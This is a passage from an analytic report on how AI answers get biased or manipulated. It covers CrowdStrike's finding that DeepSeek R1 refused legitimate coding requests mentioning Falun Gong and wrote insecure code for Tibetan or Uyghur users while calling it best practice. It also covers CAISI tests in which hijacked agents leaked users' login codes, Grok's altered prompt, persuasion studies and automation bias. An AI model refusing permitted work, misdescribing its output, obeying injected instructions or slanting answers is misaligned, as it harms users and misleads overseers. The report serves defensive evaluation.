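An outsider who plants a false memory has to get it past the developer's defences, and the memory then misleads only one user. The developer faces no such obstacle and, like an employee with the right access, can bias the answers everyone receives.

### Training and standing instructions

If a developer rewards only answers that praise a government or avoid a subject during fine-tuning, the model learns to give such answers. The effect can be large, as Bladon and Bent found with Qwen 2.5. Even someone with a copy of the model cannot find the bias by reading its numbers, because training spreads the change over billions of them. The only practical way to find it is to ask the model many questions and look for a pattern in its answers.

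A developer can also bias a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt, which takes minutes and requires no retraining. Chatbots normally don't show users this prompt.

A company can avoid the developer's system prompt by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The company then runs the model on its own computers with its own instructions, but the model keeps any bias from its training.

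### Less secure code for Tibet

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, tests whether political words affect the code that R1 writes. The researchers ran the downloaded model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not influence the results.

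They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt told R1 that it was an assistant that generates code, and usually added whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers used 121 wordings and sent each combination five times:

50 tasks × 121 wordings × 5 repeats = 30,250 prompts

The added words had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. Another AI model then graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

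R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

In one example, the researchers asked R1 to write a program in PHP to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the program, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet described the result as following "PayPal's best practices". When the request did not mention the Tibetan institution, R1 wrote a secure version.

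In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web app and included several sensitive details, among them a reference to Uyghurs. The app looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see the users' data. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the app had severe flaws. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

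R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its visible reasoning. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from training.

### How large and how certain is the effect?

CrowdStrike describes the increase for Tibet as "almost 50%", and its introduction says "up to 50%". Its own figures give a smaller number:

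27.2% − 19% = 8.2 percentage points

8.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 43%

Rounding does not explain the difference, because the relative increase would be only 47% even if the 19% were really 18.5%. A headline of "50%" could also make readers think that half the code was vulnerable. Mentioning Tibet added about eight vulnerable programs per 100 to the 19 that would have been vulnerable anyway. A company that checked only its politically sensitive code would therefore miss most of the flaws.

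R1 wrote 250 programs for each wording. For the Tibet wording, 68 were vulnerable, when about 48 would be normal. If the programs are independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But among 120 wordings with no real effect, about six should pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the Tibet result is less convincing than it would be if only one wording had been tested. CrowdStrike does not explain how it allowed for this, and the exact size of the Tibet effect is doubtful. The bias itself is more credible, because the harmful wordings concerned related subjects and R1 also refused many requests on one of them.

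The grading adds some uncertainty. A human checked 85 of the AI judge's grades and found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between wordings, but the judge could create one if the word "Tibet" in a program affected its grades. CrowdStrike also sells protection against software flaws. It did not name the two Western models whose results it published, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly.

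CrowdStrike thinks that DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which could then have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow subject makes it behave badly elsewhere. State media in the training data could also have taught R1 these associations. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. Either explanation would make the bias accidental, unlike the backdoors that outsiders plant, but a Tibetan company would still end up with an unsafe program.

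The researchers also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It often showed stronger biases than R1, so a buyer cannot avoid these biases just by choosing a model built on an American one.

R1 is almost two years old, and its results cannot replace tests of newer models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report cites independent researchers who found that political subjects made code less secure in "some Chinese models". Bot Mutiny does not name the researchers, so this could be a wider finding or CrowdStrike's own.

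### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese models. It has measured political slant in some reports and how easily an outsider can hijack an AI agent in others. Hijacking is a form of prompt injection, in which text in an email or document diverts the agent from its user's task. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

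| Model | Published | Political slant | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as US models | R1-0528, the most secure of the three, was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | Not tested |
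| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Not tested | Resisted all public attacks, but weaker than closed US models against tailored ones |

The figure of four times as many narratives comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because four times a very small rate can still be small. CAISI's December evaluation of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more informative. CAISI asked questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. Kimi was about as slanted in Chinese as R1-0528, the most slanted Chinese model CAISI had tested, but showed little slant in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have made Kimi look much more neutral. The scores in the two reports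 are not comparable because CAISI used more questions for Kimi than for DeepSeek.

CAISI calls the Kimi measure a censorship score, although it counts agreement with talking points. The difference matters to users, who will notice when a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square but may not notice when it repeats the official account.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in early hijacking tests, R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models. By July 2026, results had improved. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known attacks on agents that handled simulated emails, calendars and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. They then used software that searched for attacks tailored to each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts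 than hijacking other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking closed US ones.

That comparison partly reflects how companies deploy the models. CAISI tested the US models with the safeguards their developers add, and the Chinese models without any extra protection, as a company hosting its own copy might run them. The comparison is useful to such a company, but it does not show that the Chinese models themselves are weaker. The tailored attacks also covered only one malicious task and one route into the agent.

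CAISI's later work on Chinese models has concentrated on their ability to attack computers. Its July assessment with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers this subject. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a September assessment of GLM-5.3 on the same subject. The Kimi K2 figures on slant are now a year old, so anyone choosing a newer Chinese model needs to run their own test for slant.

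CAISI also has a political task. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Its slant test measures whether a model repeats Chinese Communist Party positions, so it would not detect a model that repeats American ones. But CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese models, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Researchers outside the government, including Waight and colleagues, have also found slant in DeepSeek's models.

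Some of DeepSeek's biases have no obvious link to Chinese censorship. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, in *Hawkish AI?*, gave a DeepSeek model foreign-policy scenarios and found that its preferences resembled those of other models already known to favour escalation. A test that looked only for party talking points would miss these biases.

### Chinese models in American companies

In a November report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that Chinese open-weight models are spreading through the American economy as Huawei's telecoms equipment once did. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. The two committees had gone further in an April letter to Airbnb,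 saying that Chinese models manipulate some information and suppress the rest.

Bot Mutiny details the investigation's findings on three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including a bill of materials that names the models inside a product, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

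The Huawei comparison is weaker than it looks. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs its models on US-based providers' infrastructure, and a downloaded model changes only if Airbnb changes it. Beijing could order a developer to slant the next version, but that would not affect the copy Airbnb already has. Any bias or backdoor already in that copy would remain.

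These examples also show how widely companies use Chinese models, but they aren't evidence that the models have misled anyone. Airbnb's customers mostly ask about bookings and refunds, where how a model describes the Communist Party may never matter. CrowdStrike's results suggest a more relevant concern, that the assistant might give worse help with bookings in Taipei or Lhasa, which Airbnb could test in an afternoon.

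The chairmen accept that companies have good reasons to use Chinese models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they mention competitive performance, lower costs and greater customisation. Executives such as Coinbase's Brian Armstrong have openly promoted Chinese models as a way to save money, according to a news report on Slashdot. Mark Montgomery, a security expert who told Smalley that the House report is important, says companies will always neglect security to save money.

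Other critics of Chinese models favour different remedies. An August 2026 article in Just Security, written before the report came out, rejects both a ban and complacency, calling instead for more evidence on the risks. An analysis in War on the Rocks points out that AI software from any country is extremely hard to audit, and warns the United States against copying China's protectionism.

A ban based on nationality would probably reduce exposure to the party's views in the most sensitive systems, where even a few mistakes could do serious harm. Elsewhere it would be a poor guide, because it would reject a Chinese model that passed every relevant test and accept an untested American one. The bill of materials is the more useful proposal, because Cursor's customers could not have tested for biases inherited from Moonshot's model without knowing that Cursor used it.

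### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's American company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X, the standing instructions that shape its answers, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. xAI said the change, which required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its internal policies and core values.

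According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got around it. Aggregoctt's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that, after a similar incident in February, an xAI engineering leader said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. xAI reversed that change after users noticed it.

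xAI promised three things after the May incident: to publish Grok's system prompts and a record of changes on the website GitHub, to stop employees from changing prompts without a review, and to have staff watch for problems around the clock. It did publish the prompts. They did not end the trouble, however, and xAI later reversed other prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers, as The Decoder reports.

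The public account of who was responsible comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one unauthorised person. But the effect on the answers is not in doubt, and it shows how much power an insider has. One edit affected Grok's replies across X within hours, while the attackers in the earlier cases had to publish pages and wait for a search to find them, or plant documents months before anyone trained a model. The replies also reached people who had never asked Grok anything, because X users could read them in public threads.

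The edit was easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction to favour one antivirus product whenever two were about equally good would be much harder to spot. To find it, someone would have to compare many answers from before and after the edit.

### Testing with irrelevant words

CrowdStrike advises companies to test AI systems in the setting where they will use them, because general benchmarks are not enough. A company can copy CrowdStrike's method by taking tasks from its own work, changing a detail that should not matter, such as the customer's country or religion, and comparing the results.

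The test needs to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed for each version, where p is the average failure rate of the two versions and d is the difference to detect:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

CrowdStrike's figures give p = 0.231 and d = 0.082, so n is about 420. With 420 programs that mention Tibet and 420 that do not, a company would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a bias half as large with the same probability would take four times as many programs. Software can run these tests cheaply, but people should check some of the grades, especially if an AI judge can see the political words.

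Testers can find only the biases they think to look for. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases in a Chinese model were fairly easy to anticipate. A model might react just as badly to a competitor's name or an unusual surname, and testers would not know which to try first. Companies can reduce this risk by leaving irrelevant details out of prompts, since a coding assistant rarely needs to know where the customer is. They should also check all generated code with ordinary security tools. R1 wrote vulnerable code in almost a fifth of cases when the prompt contained no political terms, so this check would be worthwhile even without the bias.

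### Published instructions and change control

When a developer publishes its system prompts, outsiders can check them for biased instructions and match a sudden change in the chatbot's answers to an edit in the prompt. The practice was rare when xAI adopted it. TechYes reports that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies checked that had made their prompts public. Grok's prompt included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical", which a reader could reasonably connect with some of Grok's odder replies.

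But outsiders cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. An employee who bypasses a review might also leave an edit out of the public copy. Publishing the prompt also doesn't show how the model was trained. Publication works best alongside daily tests in which someone outside the company asks the same questions and looks for sudden changes in the answers.

Change control can stop a bad edit before it reaches users. A second person has to approve each change, and the software has to enforce this, because a rule that one employee can bypass at 3:15 a.m. offers little protection. The developer can then send the new prompt to a small share of users and test it with a fixed set of questions on unrelated subjects. In Grok's case, an answer about South Africa to a question about sport should have stopped the release. A developer that keeps the previous version ready can undo a mistake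 in minutes.

These controls protect a company from its employees, but they don't prevent a bias that its owners want, because the owners can approve the change themselves. Only people outside the company can detect such a bias, through their own tests or an audit with access to the prompts and training records.

### Comparing models from different makers

The easiest check for most users is to ask another company's model the same question. CrowdStrike could tell that R1's refusals were unusual because other models wrote the same code for Falun Gong almost every time. A hidden instruction in one company's model would not affect another company's answers, so users have a reason to look more closely when the two models disagree.

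The two models need to be independent, though, and different brand names do not guarantee this. Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi, for example, are both built on Moonshot's work. Training on another model's answers can also pass on biases, as the Llama version of R1 showed. According to Bot Mutiny, US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale, so even a Chinese and an American model may share some biases. Buyers should ask each supplier which model its product was built on and which models' answers it was trained on.

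## Whether people follow a biased AI adviser

A buyer can compare two models and learn that one of them may be biased, but still has to choose a product. Most of the cases so far show only that the AI's answer was altered. Some controlled experiments also measure what people decide after reading the answer.

### A biased chatbot and a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans each talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. About half the participants were Democrats and half were Republicans. The researchers created the bias by adding hidden text to every message and did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

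In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics, asked the chatbot about them, and then gave their opinions again. One topic was usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. The other was usually popular with liberals, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. On the conservative topics, talking with the conservative chatbot instead of the neutral one multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger shift to the right by about 2.7 (the regression coefficient was 0.98, and e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). On the liberal topics, it multiplied those odds by about four in both parties.

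The liberal chatbot reduced support for the conservative topics in both parties. It increased support for the liberal topics no more than the neutral chatbot did, because the neutral one also moved people to the left. An adviser can therefore change opinions even when it has not been instructed to take sides.

In the second task, participants played a city mayor who had to divide leftover funds among four services. They sent a first version to the chatbot, read its feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. The largest changes came from people whose chatbot had the opposite politics:

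| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget towards the chatbot's priorities. Some of these changes might have happened with any chatbot. The differences from the neutral chatbot were clearest in education and veterans' services for Democrats, and in education and public safety for Republicans.

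The chatbots did this mainly through emphasis. All three used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one focused more on security and the liberal one more on fairness, so a fact-checker might have found no errors in either one's answers.

Afterwards, 54% of the people who had talked with a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased, but their answers had shifted about as much as those of people who did not notice. This comparison is weaker than the main result because the groups were small and some people may have become suspicious only when the researchers asked. The researchers recommend teaching people about AI, since participants who rated their own knowledge of it as above average were less affected in one comparison. Most of the other comparisons showed no clear difference.

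The experiment is good evidence that a hidden bias can change a decision, but weak evidence of how often it would. The money was imaginary, participants had to consult the chatbot, and the researchers measured only the immediate effect of one old model.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

Much larger experiments have tested chatbots instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first.

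The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which led models to make many more claims. With this instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of methods, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not increase its persuasiveness, so the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

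A propagandist would not need a leading company's model. The researchers took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added software that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Effects on well-known candidates are smaller. In a *Nature* experiment by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI system that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chats moved their preferences by two or three points, while political advertising usually moves vote choices by less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. People probably have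 firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about an unfamiliar policy. Most office managers' opinions about antivirus products are probably more like their opinions about an unfamiliar policy.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The bias was hidden from participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to what someone faces when an outsider has planted the answer.

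### How long the effect lasts

About a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained a month later, as did 36% to 42% of the effect in the British experiments. In a newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. The researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

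In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Those who had talked with the AI gave almost 15 pence more on average. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

A short-lived effect is enough for a fraudster who needs one payment, or for a campaign that reaches people the day before they vote, but not for a government that wants to improve its image abroad.

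The participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Asking users whether an answer seems honest is therefore a poor way to detect manipulation.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

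Professionals might do better, since they can check the advice against their own knowledge. Most of the evidence below comes from medicine, where researchers can compare decisions with a known correct answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A professional makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning. An attacker could aim for either by getting an assistant to recommend a fake security product or leave out a real threat.

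In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Ordinary AI models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

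The harm from the biased model was almost four times the benefit from the ordinary one. If a model behaved like the biased one in a share x of cases and like the ordinary one in the rest, the harm would cancel the benefit when:

2.9 × (1 − x) = 11.3 × x, so x ≈ 20%

An AI system biased for one patient in five would therefore leave these clinicians no better off on average and patients in the affected group much worse off.

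People may find it especially hard to reject advice from a system that has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

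Other experiments found much less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, reports automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and made a worse diagnosis in the trial as a result.

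The difficulty of checking an AI's answer may explain part of this difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. A pathologist can look at the slide again, but the office manager cannot easily test how well an antivirus product detects new malware, so the less reassuring results may be more relevant to the office manager.

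These percentages should not be applied directly to security analysts or to military and intelligence staff. Their work includes looking for deception, which may make them more suspicious than doctors. But an analyst with hundreds of alerts to sort may have only seconds for each one, and often no quick way to find out what happened.

### Following right advice and following wrong advice

Following an AI system is a mistake only when the system is wrong, so a useful experiment has to measure both how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer and how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores all advice does the reverse.

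In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after the AI gave wrong advice.

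The doctors also judged whether any of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, and this made a large difference:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

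The doctors almost always rejected a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. That gap is too large to dismiss, though the numbers are small. The researchers also did not choose at random which answers would seem well supported, so some of the questions may have been harder.

These were ordinary AI mistakes, and only about half of the wrong answers in the bottom row seemed to have support. False answers caused by retrieval poisoning are likely to have support more often, because the attacker writes a source that backs them up, such as a planted forum comment or fake customer-service page.

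### An adviser that is wrong in 3% of cases

Average accuracy says little about an adviser whose mistakes someone else has chosen. Suppose a company's purchasing team makes 1,000 decisions a year. A mistake costs $100 in 970 of them and $20,000 in the other 30, which are large contracts. Without AI, the team gets 70% of both kinds right. It then starts using an AI adviser that is right 97% of the time, and it responds to well-sourced advice as the doctors did, adopting right advice 77% of the time and resisting wrong advice 35% of the time. Its chance of making the right decision becomes:

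when the adviser is right: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.77 ≈ 93%

when the adviser is wrong: 0.70 × 0.35 ≈ 25%

The adviser's 30 mistakes can fall at random, or an attacker can arrange for all of them to concern the large contracts. The costs below come from the unrounded figures:

| Adviser | Small mistakes | Large mistakes | All mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 291 | 9 | 300 | $209,000 |
| Wrong in 3% of cases, at random | 87 | 3 | 90 | $62,000 |
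| Wrong only on the 30 large contracts | 67 | 23 | 90 | $460,000 |

Both advisers are right 97% of the time, and both reduce the number of mistakes from 300 to 90. But the team's mistakes cost more than twice as much with the manipulated adviser as with no adviser, while the other adviser cuts that cost by 70%. A company that checked only average accuracy could not tell the two apart. The team would also have good reason to trust the manipulated adviser, because it would always be right about the small purchases that make up most of their work.

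To find the problem, the company would have to measure accuracy separately for its most expensive decisions. It makes only 30 of those a year, and the results may take months to appear, so it might lose a lot of money first.

### Warnings and explanations

A warning about bias can make people more resistant to an AI's answers, but it does not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who believed an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to correct the misconception in a conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the other political party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. Among people who had held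 the misconception strongly, 22.1% of those who saw this version completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning.

The chatbot was giving the view that most academic economists hold, so in this experiment the warning weakened the effect of good information, though most of the persuasion remained. A more general notice, which said that models have biases and that AI companies try to correct them, had a weaker effect than the partisan warnings. The permanent notice that AI can make mistakes is even vaguer, and users see it every day, so it may work less well.

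AI training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which researchers planted errors in a model's advice to doctors with AI training. According to the review of AI use by psychologists, such doctors showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Half of the clinicians saw a heatmap, an overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas the model had relied on. With heatmaps, the biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example in which the heatmap marked bones, which reveal a patient's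 age, instead of the lungs. Clinicians had to recognize this as evidence of bias, and some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

An LLM's written explanation is easier to read than a heatmap, but an attacker can influence it too. If an attacker plants a page claiming that a fake antivirus product won an independent test, the model can give that as its reason for recommending the product.

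### Citations and a first opinion

Chanda and colleagues' results show that citations help people follow correct advice. Citations also make wrong advice more convincing when the source appears to support it. A planted source will support it, so readers also need to check who published the page and whether any independent source supports the same claim.

Another common suggestion is to decide before looking at the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a trial with 70 American doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who formed their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better. The trial shows that deciding first may make doctors do worse when the AI is good. The researchers did not plant any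 wrong advice, so the trial doesn't measure how much deciding first protects doctors when the AI is bad.

Other experiments suggest that answering first does not protect people much by itself. The dermatology doctors had all recorded their own answers before they gave up 23 correct ones. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment had also drawn up a budget before they asked the chatbot about it.

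Recording the user's first answer is still useful because it shows when the AI changed their mind. In the dermatology study, between 133 and 238 of the 736 answers changed, depending on how many doctors switched from one wrong answer to another. A hospital could have a colleague review only the cases where the answer changed. Users should also leave their first answer out of their question to the AI, because Everett and colleagues saw signs that their model's supposedly independent analysis drew on what the doctor had already written.

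### A second reviewer

Official guidance often calls for human oversight of AI systems, but a second person helps only if that person can reach a different conclusion. Everyone in the experiments above decided alone, so the purchasing example can give only a rough estimate of how much a reviewer would help. In that example, the manipulated adviser led the team to make about 23 wrong decisions on large contracts. A reviewer who reads the same AI answer and the same planted source has about a 25% chance of being right, the same as the first person, and would catch only five or six of those errors. A reviewer who never sees the AI's answer and works from separate sources would be right 70% of the time and would catch about 16.

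This calculation assumes that the two people make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. They may have the same gaps in their knowledge, and a junior reviewer may be reluctant to contradict a manager.

Independent review takes about as much work as making the decision again. That is practical for 30 large contracts, but reviewing 1,000 purchases this way would defeat the purpose of using AI. The company should choose which decisions to review by what a mistake would cost, not by how confident the AI sounds or how uneasy the buyer feels, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study felt no more deceived when a persuader's claims were less accurate.

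### When people ignore AI or never meet a manipulated answer

Biased AI advice may matter less than the experiments suggest, because people often ignore AI advice, even when it is good. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to an LLM and others only their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the LLM and 74% for those without it, while the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a real clinical setting, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors who had it were not copying its assessments.

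But people who ignore good advice do not necessarily reject bad advice. In the dermatology study, doctors failed to adopt correct advice in 36% of the cases where they needed it, and followed wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they had been right. Discounting all AI advice would protect people from manipulation only if they also gave up most of its benefits.

The argument that manipulated answers are rare is stronger. In experiments, every participant encounters the persuasive chatbot, and the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people may choose to have such conversations outside a paid study, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Someone who asked a chatbot about the Talarico video probably spent less than a minute on the answer. But short texts also have some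 effect. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. That was an advantage of 3.6 points, so the message alone must have moved opinions by about 7 points.

The risk from any one answer is probably small for most users. It is higher for people an attacker has targeted, and for anyone who asks about a subject with few sources besides the planted text. These people may also be easier to persuade than the participants in the experiments, most of whom started with their own opinion or diagnosis. A traveller who asks for an airline's phone number, for example, has no earlier answer in mind and will probably call the number the AI gives.

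## Official guidance on securing and checking AI information

Independent review catches mistakes late and takes a lot of staff time, so organisations also need controls that act before anyone reads the answer. The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the main official advice, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice is voluntary, and in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages these organisations to review it.

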